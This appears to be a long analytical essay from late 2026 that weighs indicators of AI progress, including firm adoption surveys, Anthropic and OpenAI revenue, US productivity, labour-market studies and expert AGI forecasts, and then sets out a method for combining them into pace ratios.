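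*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the survey's old wording. Under the new wording, the share seems to have risen from about 18% at the turn of the year to just over 20% in August, a growth rate of roughly a fifth a year. The survey is too noisy to give a precise rate, but adoption doesn't seem to have sped up during the months when AI agents improved so much.

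The level also depends on who is counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gives two figures for the same firms at the same time:

| Group | Share using AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counted once | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| US firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| US individuals, generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |
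| EU firms with ten or more employees | 20% | 2025 |

If one firm with 300 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each don't, only 10% of the firms use it, but 77% of the employees work for a firm that does. The share of workers who say they use AI, which Allen also reports, may be even higher because people use chatbots without their managers knowing.

The European figure comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* gives the series as 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The series leaves out the smallest firms, so it isn't directly comparable with the American one. Differences within Europe are more informative. According to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, 42% of firms in Denmark used AI in 2025, compared with 5.2% in Romania. Firms in both countries can buy much the same models, so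 model capabilities can't explain the eightfold difference. Language, industry mix and staff's digital skills are more likely reasons.

### A few customers use a great deal

These surveys count a firm that drafts one email with AI the same as a firm that runs a hundred agents all day. AI companies' records give a better idea of how much their customers use. Sacra's profile of Anthropic, which relies heavily on the company's stock-market prospectus, reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they generated $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, at around $230 each.

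Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning customers who spent $1 million a year earlier now spend about $9 million. The company's sales grew 12-fold over the year to the third quarter. If the two figures cover comparable customers and periods, about three-quarters of its current revenue comes from customers it already had a year earlier. Spending on AI can therefore grow very fast while the share of firms using it hardly changes.

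Customers also pay mostly for what they use. Consumption charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the growth doesn't come mainly from unused subscriptions. But some buyers are software companies that build the models into their own products. If a start-up spends its investors' money on AI and then fails to sell its product, the spending still counts as AI revenue. The five largest accounts supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so spending of this kind by a few customers could make up a significant share of the total.

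### Revenue growth has returned to its 2025 pace

Todd calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game, since companies pay only if they expect something useful in return. In May 2026 Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

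Part of that apparent acceleration came from adding together two companies with different growth rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. If OpenAI started with $20 billion and grew 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic started with $9 billion and grew 10-fold, their combined revenue would grow 5.5-fold in the first year and 7.2-fold in the second, even though neither company had sped up. Todd therefore asked whether Anthropic, once it was the larger of the two, would keep its pace, causing total AI revenue to accelerate, or slow towards OpenAI's.

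*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes Anthropic's third-quarter figures from the company's amended prospectus. OpenAI is still private, and its figures for the quarter come from people familiar with its finances, as relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Growth over the year | Latest quarter's growth, annualised |
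|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn | 12-fold | 4.6-fold |
| OpenAI | $3.8bn | $6.7bn | $10.0bn | 2.6-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Both | $5.2bn | $18.3bn | $27.0bn | 5-fold | 4.8-fold |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed and OpenAI's sped up until the two rates were almost the same, and combined growth fell back to about its 2025 pace. Monthly figures lead to a similar estimate. In early April, OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $24 billion and Anthropic's was about $30 billion, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*. By the end of October, they were about $50 billion and $80 billion. The combined run rate thus grew 2.4-fold in seven months, equivalent to about 4.5-fold a year.

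Anthropic's statements over the year also show the slowdown. Its run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May (Willison, 2026). Sacra puts it at $65 billion in July. Over the next three months, Anthropic added about as much as it had between May and July, but from a larger base.

Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% in the third quarter instead of 47%, still far below the second quarter's 144%. A shortage of computing power may have mattered more. Anthropic bought expensive short-term capacity over the summer, and Todd had warned in May that there wasn't enough compute to sustain the growth of early 2026.

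### What counts as revenue

The two companies' revenue figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 and the provider keeps $20, counting the full payment gives $100 of revenue, and counting only the developer's share gives $80. This difference affects the level of revenue much more than its growth, unless the share of sales through cloud providers is changing.

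Run rates are even looser measures. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but later reports put its run rate at the end of that month at about $50 billion. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the quarter's accounts. At $70 billion a year, September alone would have brought in $5.8 billion of the quarter's $10 billion, leaving $2.1 billion each for July and August, which is less than OpenAI averaged in the spring. Mills's sources must have counted more kinds of sales or extrapolated from a few very good days. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that companies sometimes base a run rate on a single day, and that OpenAI wouldn't explain how it calculates its own.

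The newest figures are weaker. Forlini cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its plan. The report attributes this partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but the larger GPT-6.2 model came out only in November, so it can't explain a flat October. Google and Amazon have also released competing models, and customers who switch suppliers lower one company's revenue without using less AI. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate is still climbing, though the company warned investors that growth may slow.

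If both companies stayed at these run rates through December, they would take in roughly $33 billion in the fourth quarter, which is growth of 2.2-fold a year. To match the third quarter's growth rate, they would need about $40 billion.

### Productivity is growing at its usual rate

Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annualised rate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Productivity rose by about 0.9% in the quarter and would rise by 3.6% over a year if it kept growing at that pace, which it rarely does. The second quarter's rate was 1.4%, according to the first estimate in the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

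Productivity growth is steadier over a full year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* measures growth from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. An earlier release from the bureau put average growth over the current business cycle at 2.2% a year, so productivity growth in the year of the AI agents has so far been about average.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site, interprets the data more optimistically. Businesses have been producing more with nearly the same hours worked for several quarters, and the Lab lists early effects of AI as one possible reason, along with other efficiency gains and workers moving to jobs that suit them better. AI may have contributed, but national statistics can't separate these causes.

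An AI effect of the expected size would be very hard to see in the productivity data anyway. Suppose 41% of workers use AI and it saves each of them 3% of their time, about what Danish workers reported in 2024. If they turned all the saved time into output, productivity would be 1.2% higher, which is 0.4 percentage points a year over three years. A single update raised the Bureau's cycle average by half that much, from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because the Bureau had revised down its count of hours worked.

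The AI industry is also still small relative to the American economy. Its combined run rate of $130 billion, much of it from abroad, equals about 0.4% of American GDP. Even if customers gained three dollars for every dollar they paid, their gains would equal little more than 1% of GDP. The industry can't stay this small for long if revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, because two more such years would take it past $3 trillion.

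### Earnings in Denmark, young workers in America

Studies of individual workers can detect effects that don't show up in national averages. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 working paper, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and again in 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect, including accounting, teaching and software development. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how these had changed for workers who had and hadn't adopted chatbots, and for workplaces that did and didn't encourage their use.

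Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations they studied, and their margins of error ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time. These results are compatible because Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers' pay. A 3% gain would therefore raise earnings by 0.1% to 0.2%, far too little for the study to detect.

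Denmark is a good place to study the effects of AI because its firms lead the EU in using it. But the data end in 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and agents that work alone for hours didn't exist. The study is strong evidence that chatbots changed little in their first two years, but it provides almost no information about 2026.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found a larger effect in a narrower group. They used monthly ADP payroll records for millions of American workers to track employment by age, and ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed ones, a figure revised to 16% that November. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The drop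 was concentrated where people use AI to replace work instead of assisting with it, and the effect was much larger on the number of jobs than on pay.

Critics pointed out that the decline began soon after ChatGPT came out, when few firms had changed anything because of it. Interest rates had just risen sharply, and technology companies were shedding staff they had hired during the pandemic. The study had already partly accounted for this by comparing workers within the same firm in the same month, which removes any shock that hits a whole firm equally, and by repeating the analysis without technology firms. These checks don't rule out a shock that makes firms cut junior programmers first. Yale's Budget Lab also found in October 2025 that the overall mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods of technological change. But Guy Lichtinger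 and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini studied the records of 285,000 American firms and found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI relative to firms that didn't, mostly because the adopters hired fewer people.

The Danish and American results may both be right. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, a 13% fall in their employment lowers total employment by about 1%, which hardly changes an average over all ages. A firm can also stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of existing staff. The American effect is probably real, but it is unclear how much of it comes from AI, and the early part of the decline is the least convincing.

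### Why output can trail capability by years

A capable model raises output only after someone changes how the work is done. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 83% of workers used chatbots when their employer encouraged it, compared with 47% when their employer didn't, although both groups could use the same models. Firms also have to train staff, connect the models to their records, and decide who checks the results and what happens when an agent makes a mistake.

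The usual historical comparison is electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David noted that American factories were only about half electrified around 1920, four decades after the first power stations opened. Early adopters replaced one big steam engine with one electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

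Reorganising can even make productivity look worse at first. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce 100 units, and it assigns 10 of them to redesign its work around AI for two years:

| Year | Workers producing | Output of each | Measured output per worker | Including the redesign work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
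| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 110 | 99 | 109 |
| 3 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Official statistics would show a 10% fall in productivity followed by a boom. But in the first two years, the 10 workers were building something valuable that statisticians don't count as output. If we value it at 100 units per worker, productivity never fell. The measured figures understate growth while firms are investing and overstate it when the investment pays off. In a 2021 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting such hidden investments in software and related technology would have put American productivity almost 16% above the official level by the end of 2017.

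Falling prices also hide part of the growth in use. The quantity people buy is their spending divided by the price. If the price of a fixed capability falls 13-fold in a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, and spending on it rises 4-fold, its use rises 4 × 13 = 52-fold. A statistician who recorded only a halving of the price would report 8-fold growth. Customers spend much of their money on newer, more expensive models, so 52 is too high for the market as a whole. The benefit also grows less than use does, because people do the most valuable tasks first, and a task that becomes worthwhile only at a thirteenth of the old price was probably not worth much.

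GDP also leaves out the value people get from free services. Sacra estimates that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, but only about 100 million pay OpenAI. When a firm buys AI to make something else, statisticians subtract the purchase from the firm's output to avoid counting it twice. The AI adds to GDP only to the extent that the firm produces more, or produces the same amount and frees resources that are used elsewhere.

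### What the next figures should look like

Sceptics can argue that benchmarks are inflated, because if models could really do a week of expert work for a few dollars, far more than a fifth of firms would use them, and adoption wouldn't have slowed in 2026. The fact that models do much worse at real work than on tests gives this argument some support. But it is hard to explain why Anthropic's existing customers have increased their spending ninefold if the models aren't becoming more useful, since these customers know what the models can do for them and pay by the amount they use.

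The alternative is that use trails capability by years. This fits the gap between Denmark and Romania, the effect of an employer's encouragement and the history of electricity. Its weakness is that it can excuse almost any disappointing number, so it needs predictions with dates:

| Next figures | If benchmarks are inflated | If use trails capability |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI, during 2027 | Levels off at 20% to 25% | Keeps rising, including among small firms |
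| Anthropic's net revenue retention | Falls quickly towards 100% | Stays at several hundred percent |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, Q4 2026 | Nearer $33 billion | Nearer $40 billion |
| US productivity growth, early 2027 | About 2% | About 2% |
| US productivity growth, 2028 onwards | About 2% | Clearly above 2.2% for several years |

Readers can check the revenue row first, but it is also the easiest to misread, because a chip shortage or a price war could hold revenue down even if customers wanted much more AI. The next productivity release won't distinguish between the two views, since both imply the same figure. Comparing industries would be a faster test. If use trails capability, productivity should pick up in fields such as software and finance, where firms already use AI heavily, well before the national average moves. If productivity stays flat even in those fields through 2027,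 while firms there spend several times more on AI each year, the sceptics will have a much stronger case than they do now.

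## Why do expert forecasts differ from the trend lines and from each other?

Forecasters can see both the fast-rising test scores and the ordinary productivity figures, but they weigh them very differently. In spring 2026, the median expert on a large panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that beats strong professionals at all desk work, in 2050. In August, 91% of the Anthropic employees who answered a company poll expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Much of this gap exists because the two surveys asked about different events. But experts also disagree when they answer identical questions, and they have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests.

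### The panel behind the 2050 forecast

The 2050 figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the eighth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has 339 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), including AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. LEAP also polls members of the public and superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate forecasting. All three groups answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

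The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile 2025 professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost at most five times as much as human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They also gave the year they would expect this if it happened.

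The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and 2047. The years therefore leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' figures puts it back in:

| By the year | Chance if AGI comes this century | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

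On these figures, the overall chance passes 50% around 2057, not 2050. The 2057 date is approximate because the median probability and the median year may come from different people.

The best evidence of how the panel's views have changed comes from a different question, about AI's impact by 2040. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated that impact on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups now expect AI to have a larger impact, but we can't infer from these ratings how far their expected date for AGI has moved.

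### Anthropic's staff and the timelines specialists

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's staff with American adults. According to the Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and both groups answered mostly the same questions.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
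| Share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 (average) | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

(The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the fourth only those who use AI at work.)

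Anthropic's economists used their own model of the economy to calculate the growth rates in the last row, 17.1% and 5.4%, from each person's answers. The rates therefore depend on the model as well as on the answers. Even the public's figure is about twice the normal American growth rate, which suggests that the model turns fairly modest expectations into a large boom.

People who specialise in AI timelines also tend to give early dates. In July 2026, Wiblin said that fully automated AI research would be shocking in 2026, imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, with a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s. He quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working on AI governance for the US government, as writing in March that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. The AI Futures Project computes its dates from a model, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*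 (2026) moved them slightly earlier.

### One discovery or every occupation

These dates refer to different achievements. A Nobel-level discovery requires one exceptional piece of work, whereas AGI, as LEAP defines it, requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every desk job. The AGI date therefore depends on the occupation that AI masters last. If AI met the standard in a typical occupation in 2032 but not in the slowest one until 2048, AGI would arrive in 2048.

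The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone than Wiblin's or LEAP's. Its "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Someone could expect an Automated Coder in 2028, automated AI research in 2032 and LEAP's AGI in 2050 without contradicting themselves.

Experts disagree even when they answer the same questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. A shared definition of AGI would make forecasts easier to compare, but plenty of disagreement would remain. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that most debates about AGI timelines are about definitions and not technology.

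### Sixty-nine years from a change of wording

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the 50% date was 2116.

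The two dates are hard to reconcile because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. One likely reason for the gap is that "every task" sounds like a question about technology, while "every occupation" makes people think of particular surgeons, judges or salespeople and everything else their jobs involve. Each researcher saw only one of the questions, so none of them had to make the two answers consistent.

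A year earlier, the same two questions had produced dates of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the forecasts moved 13 and 48 years earlier in a single year. Forecasts that change this much probably reflect vague impressions more than worked-out beliefs, and neither set should be given much weight now.

One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of panelists would choose each description when that date came. The first report treated the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, but the two can differ, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 20% for rapid progress despite giving it zero probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*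 now has corrected wording.

The AGI question avoids that mistake by asking for the chance that a majority agrees, but the answer still depends on the panel's opinion. If AGI arrived in 2040 and the panel took five years to accept it, the correct answer would be 2045.

### Who gets asked

Sacher and colleagues think much of the gap comes from Anthropic's staff using the newest models all day. The two groups largely agree about what AI can do today. In both, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link between the two expectations is nearly the same in each group. The groups differ over how good AI will get and how much time it saves, but they don't seem to have different theories of the labour market.

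But people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and working there gives them a financial interest in its success. A single poll can't separate what staff have learned from what they believed when they arrived. Anthropic could find out by asking new employees for their forecasts on their first day and again a year later.

Working in technology doesn't seem to be enough to lead someone to forecast early dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences among the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. If the industry panelists resemble economists more than they resemble Anthropic's staff, the staff's early dates must come from something more specific to the leading AI companies, such as early access to unreleased models or the kind of person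 who wants to work there.

The public's figures also depend on who answered. The sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, so it misses adults who don't use the internet. Only the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question, and the percentages exclude them. The 39% who expect a Nobel-level discovery are therefore about 31% to 34% of everyone asked. When the pollster repeated the question in September, the figure rose from 39% to 44%, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

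### Old trends and expected slowdowns

Some forecasters predict late dates because they are slow to notice that a trend has changed, others because they know the trend but don't expect it to last. LEAP's questions about METR's time horizon help distinguish the two groups.

When the survey opened in April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, the same as METR's original estimate. The panel had apparently extended that older trend. METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, would have given about 5.8 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Mythos at 3.1 hours, already close to the median forecast for the end of the year.

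The experts' longer-range forecast, however, implies a slowdown. They gave a 50% chance that an AI model would manage tasks of eight hours or more, at 80% success, by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 takes only one and a quarter doublings in three to four years, which implies a pace of one doubling every two and a half years or more. Superforecasters gave 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. Some panelists may have read "eight hours or more" as including much longer tasks, but it's hard to arrive at these dates without assuming that progress will slow.

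There are respectable reasons to expect that. Wiblin expects chip production to start limiting the growth of training compute by about 2030. He also lists four uncertainties that separate people who expect superintelligence by 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away:

- how many different skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without people
- whether today's methods can teach it to cope with unfamiliar situations and have original ideas
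- how far practice on verifiable tasks carries over to other work
- whether automating research would speed it up much if computing power stayed scarce

Extrapolating the trend can also underestimate future progress. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that very few jobs are a year long in the way that fixing a bug is an hour long. Most large software projects may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But if it works even partly, the measured time horizon could soon grow much faster than the trend predicts.

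It is harder to establish whether experts in general update too slowly. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence should be unable to predict the direction of their own next revision, so a long run of revisions towards faster progress would suggest that they are updating too slowly. The researchers in Grace's surveys and the LEAP panelists both revised towards faster progress. Timelines specialists have been less consistent. Wiblin says that their dates moved later during 2025, then about a year earlier in 2026. Superforecasters have changed the most. Where they differed from the experts in LEAP's early surveys, the experts tended to expect more progress, but by spring 2026 the superforecasters had earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and the eight-hour horizon.

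### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet, but many with earlier dates can. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

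An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so one such miss proves little. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models also did significantly better than expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. These misses aren't independent, since a forecaster who failed to foresee how good language models would become would get all of them wrong, but they were all underestimates of progress.

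Although the superforecasters made larger errors on AI, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which also covered subjects such as climate change and pandemics.

Contests run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had similar results. In the first, begun in 2021, both AI experts and superforecasters predicted much lower scores than models achieved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, concludes that experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did.

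Experts have since underestimated progress again. In LEAP's survey of late 2025, the median expert expected the best 2026 score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark results outpaced most of the panel's near-term forecasts.

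A careful forecast can quickly look out of date. In February 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her January median forecast, a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, was already much too conservative. METR's suite included 19 software tasks that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

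In September, GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon was about 40 hours, well short of Cotra's revised guess. If the longest horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 85 hours by the end of the year. The revision was probably in the right direction, but may have gone slightly too far. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this won't happen, which would be consistent with a 10% forecast.

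### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasts of what AI will do to jobs and companies have a more mixed record. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists ten years later. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, by Wiblin's account, the share was 80% even at Anthropic.

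Forecasts that extend a steep trend can also fail within months. In July 2026 Wiblin said that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined revenue run rate of more than $200 billion by year's end. In late November the combined rate was about $130 billion, and its growth had slowed.

The Census Bureau asks American businesses about their current and expected use of AI, which has produced the most systematic forecasts of this kind. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compared expected with actual use from 2023 to 2026. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently their forecasts have been close. Many were too optimistic at first even though they were predicting their own behaviour only a few months ahead, which should be much easier than predicting AGI.

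A forecast can also predict an event correctly but get the date wrong. Wiblin recalls suggesting a year or two earlier that AI was about to bring a renaissance in mathematics. In July he thought it hadn't come, but by the autumn OpenAI's models were producing groundbreaking results.

### Do errors on tests carry over?

If experts underestimate AI on benchmarks, their date for AGI may also be too late, though that doesn't necessarily follow. Suppose they are off by a factor of two, roughly the difference between doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months. Halving the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would bring their AGI date forward to 2038.

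That calculation assumes that the experts' error applies to all 24 years. But they already expected AI to handle day-long software tasks at 80% success by 2030, so waiting for that ability can account for at most four of those years. If only those four years should be halved, AGI arrives in 2048. The two answers are ten years apart, and the choice between them depends on what the panel thinks will take from 2030 to 2050. If it is mostly work that requires judgement, or reliability in the hardest occupations, past surprises on mathematics and coding tests are weak evidence about how long it will take.

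The choice of scored questions also makes the error look more general than it is. Organisers need questions that will resolve within a few years, and benchmarks suit this need well. Developers work hard to raise scores on many of the same benchmarks. Forecasters might have made smaller errors, or erred in the other direction, on questions about cafés run by AI or the quality of research plans.

LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system that works in every desk job at a reasonable price, but doesn't require anyone to use it. Slow progress on messy work is therefore a reason to forecast a later date, but slow adoption isn't. I expect the benchmark record to justify moving the 2050 forecast somewhat earlier, but not nearly enough to halve the time remaining.

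Forecasts of the steps in between would provide better evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding contests on milestones six to 24 months away and recording each forecaster's accuracy. Organisers could include the share of freelance projects that AI completes to a client's satisfaction, or the number of occupations in which employers prefer its work. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted what would follow from several hypothetical developments in AI. Questions like these show whether two people disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what would happen next. Eighteen people are too few to settle either disagreement, but a panel of LEAP's size could answer the same questions every year.

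## How can the indicators be combined into one estimate?

Depending on the indicator, AI progress since late 2025 has been anywhere from no faster than before to seven times as fast. To combine the indicators into one estimate, forecasters need to decide exactly what they want to know, sort the indicators by type and convert them to a common unit. They then need to find the errors the indicators share, weight each indicator by how much it bears on the question, and check the answer against data they haven't used.

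### Decide what to estimate

Chan and Huamani (2026) open their Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. They later give METR's actual finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast at "well specified tasks". Someone who read only the opening could conclude that Anthropic now builds a model in half the time, or that its models are improving twice as fast at everything, neither of which METR found.

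The baseline also varies. METR compared the latest year with March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra describes the baseline as the previous twelve months. Anthropic's safety threshold uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. These baselines give the same ratio only if the earlier pace was steady.

A usable question should specify the models, the kind of work and the two periods being compared. One example is whether the best models from any company have improved at well-specified tasks at least twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times, the answer could be yes for Anthropic's models but no for the best models overall.

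### Sort the indicators

Computing power, spending and the number of researchers are inputs. Benchmark indexes, time horizons and pretraining loss measure test performance, although pretraining loss is measured before the model's training is finished. Adoption, revenue and productivity reflect use. Expert forecasts and employees' estimates of how much AI helps them are opinions.

A change usually appears in the inputs first, then in test results and last in use.

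Sorting the indicators also helps separate opinions from measurements. Todd notes that Anthropic's researchers said Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive at the median, and that the average answer for Mythos a few months later was four times. At that rate, their productivity would rise 16-fold a year. But these answers are opinions, and developers have overestimated their own speed before. Classing them as data on use would make them look like measurements of a very large acceleration.

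Some indicators fit two groups. Todd also watches the price of renting AI chips, which normally falls by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in the four months before his May analysis. He reasons that a chip rents for about $2 an hour and can run roughly ten GPT-5-level AI workers, so the price has a lot of room to rise if those workers become more valuable. But a chip shortage would also raise the price, so interpreting it requires a second indicator, such as chip sales.

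### Put changes of pace into one unit

Index points, hours and dollars can't be averaged, but changes in their pace can at least be compared. A convenient unit is years of earlier progress per year:

pace ratio = later slope ÷ earlier slope

For anything that grows by a steady percentage, we measure the rate of progress as the slope of the logarithm. If a time horizon used to double every 7 months and now doubles every 3.5, models now make as much progress in one year as they used to make in two.

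| Indicator | Earlier pace | Later pace | Years of earlier progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fell 0.022 a year | Falls 0.156 a year since February 2026 | 7.1 |
| Anthropic's AECI | March 2024 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Best ECI score | 14 points a year | 17 to 21 points a year since December 2025 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| METR's time horizon | Doubled every 89 to 131 days | Doubles about every 110 days | 0.8 to 1.2 |
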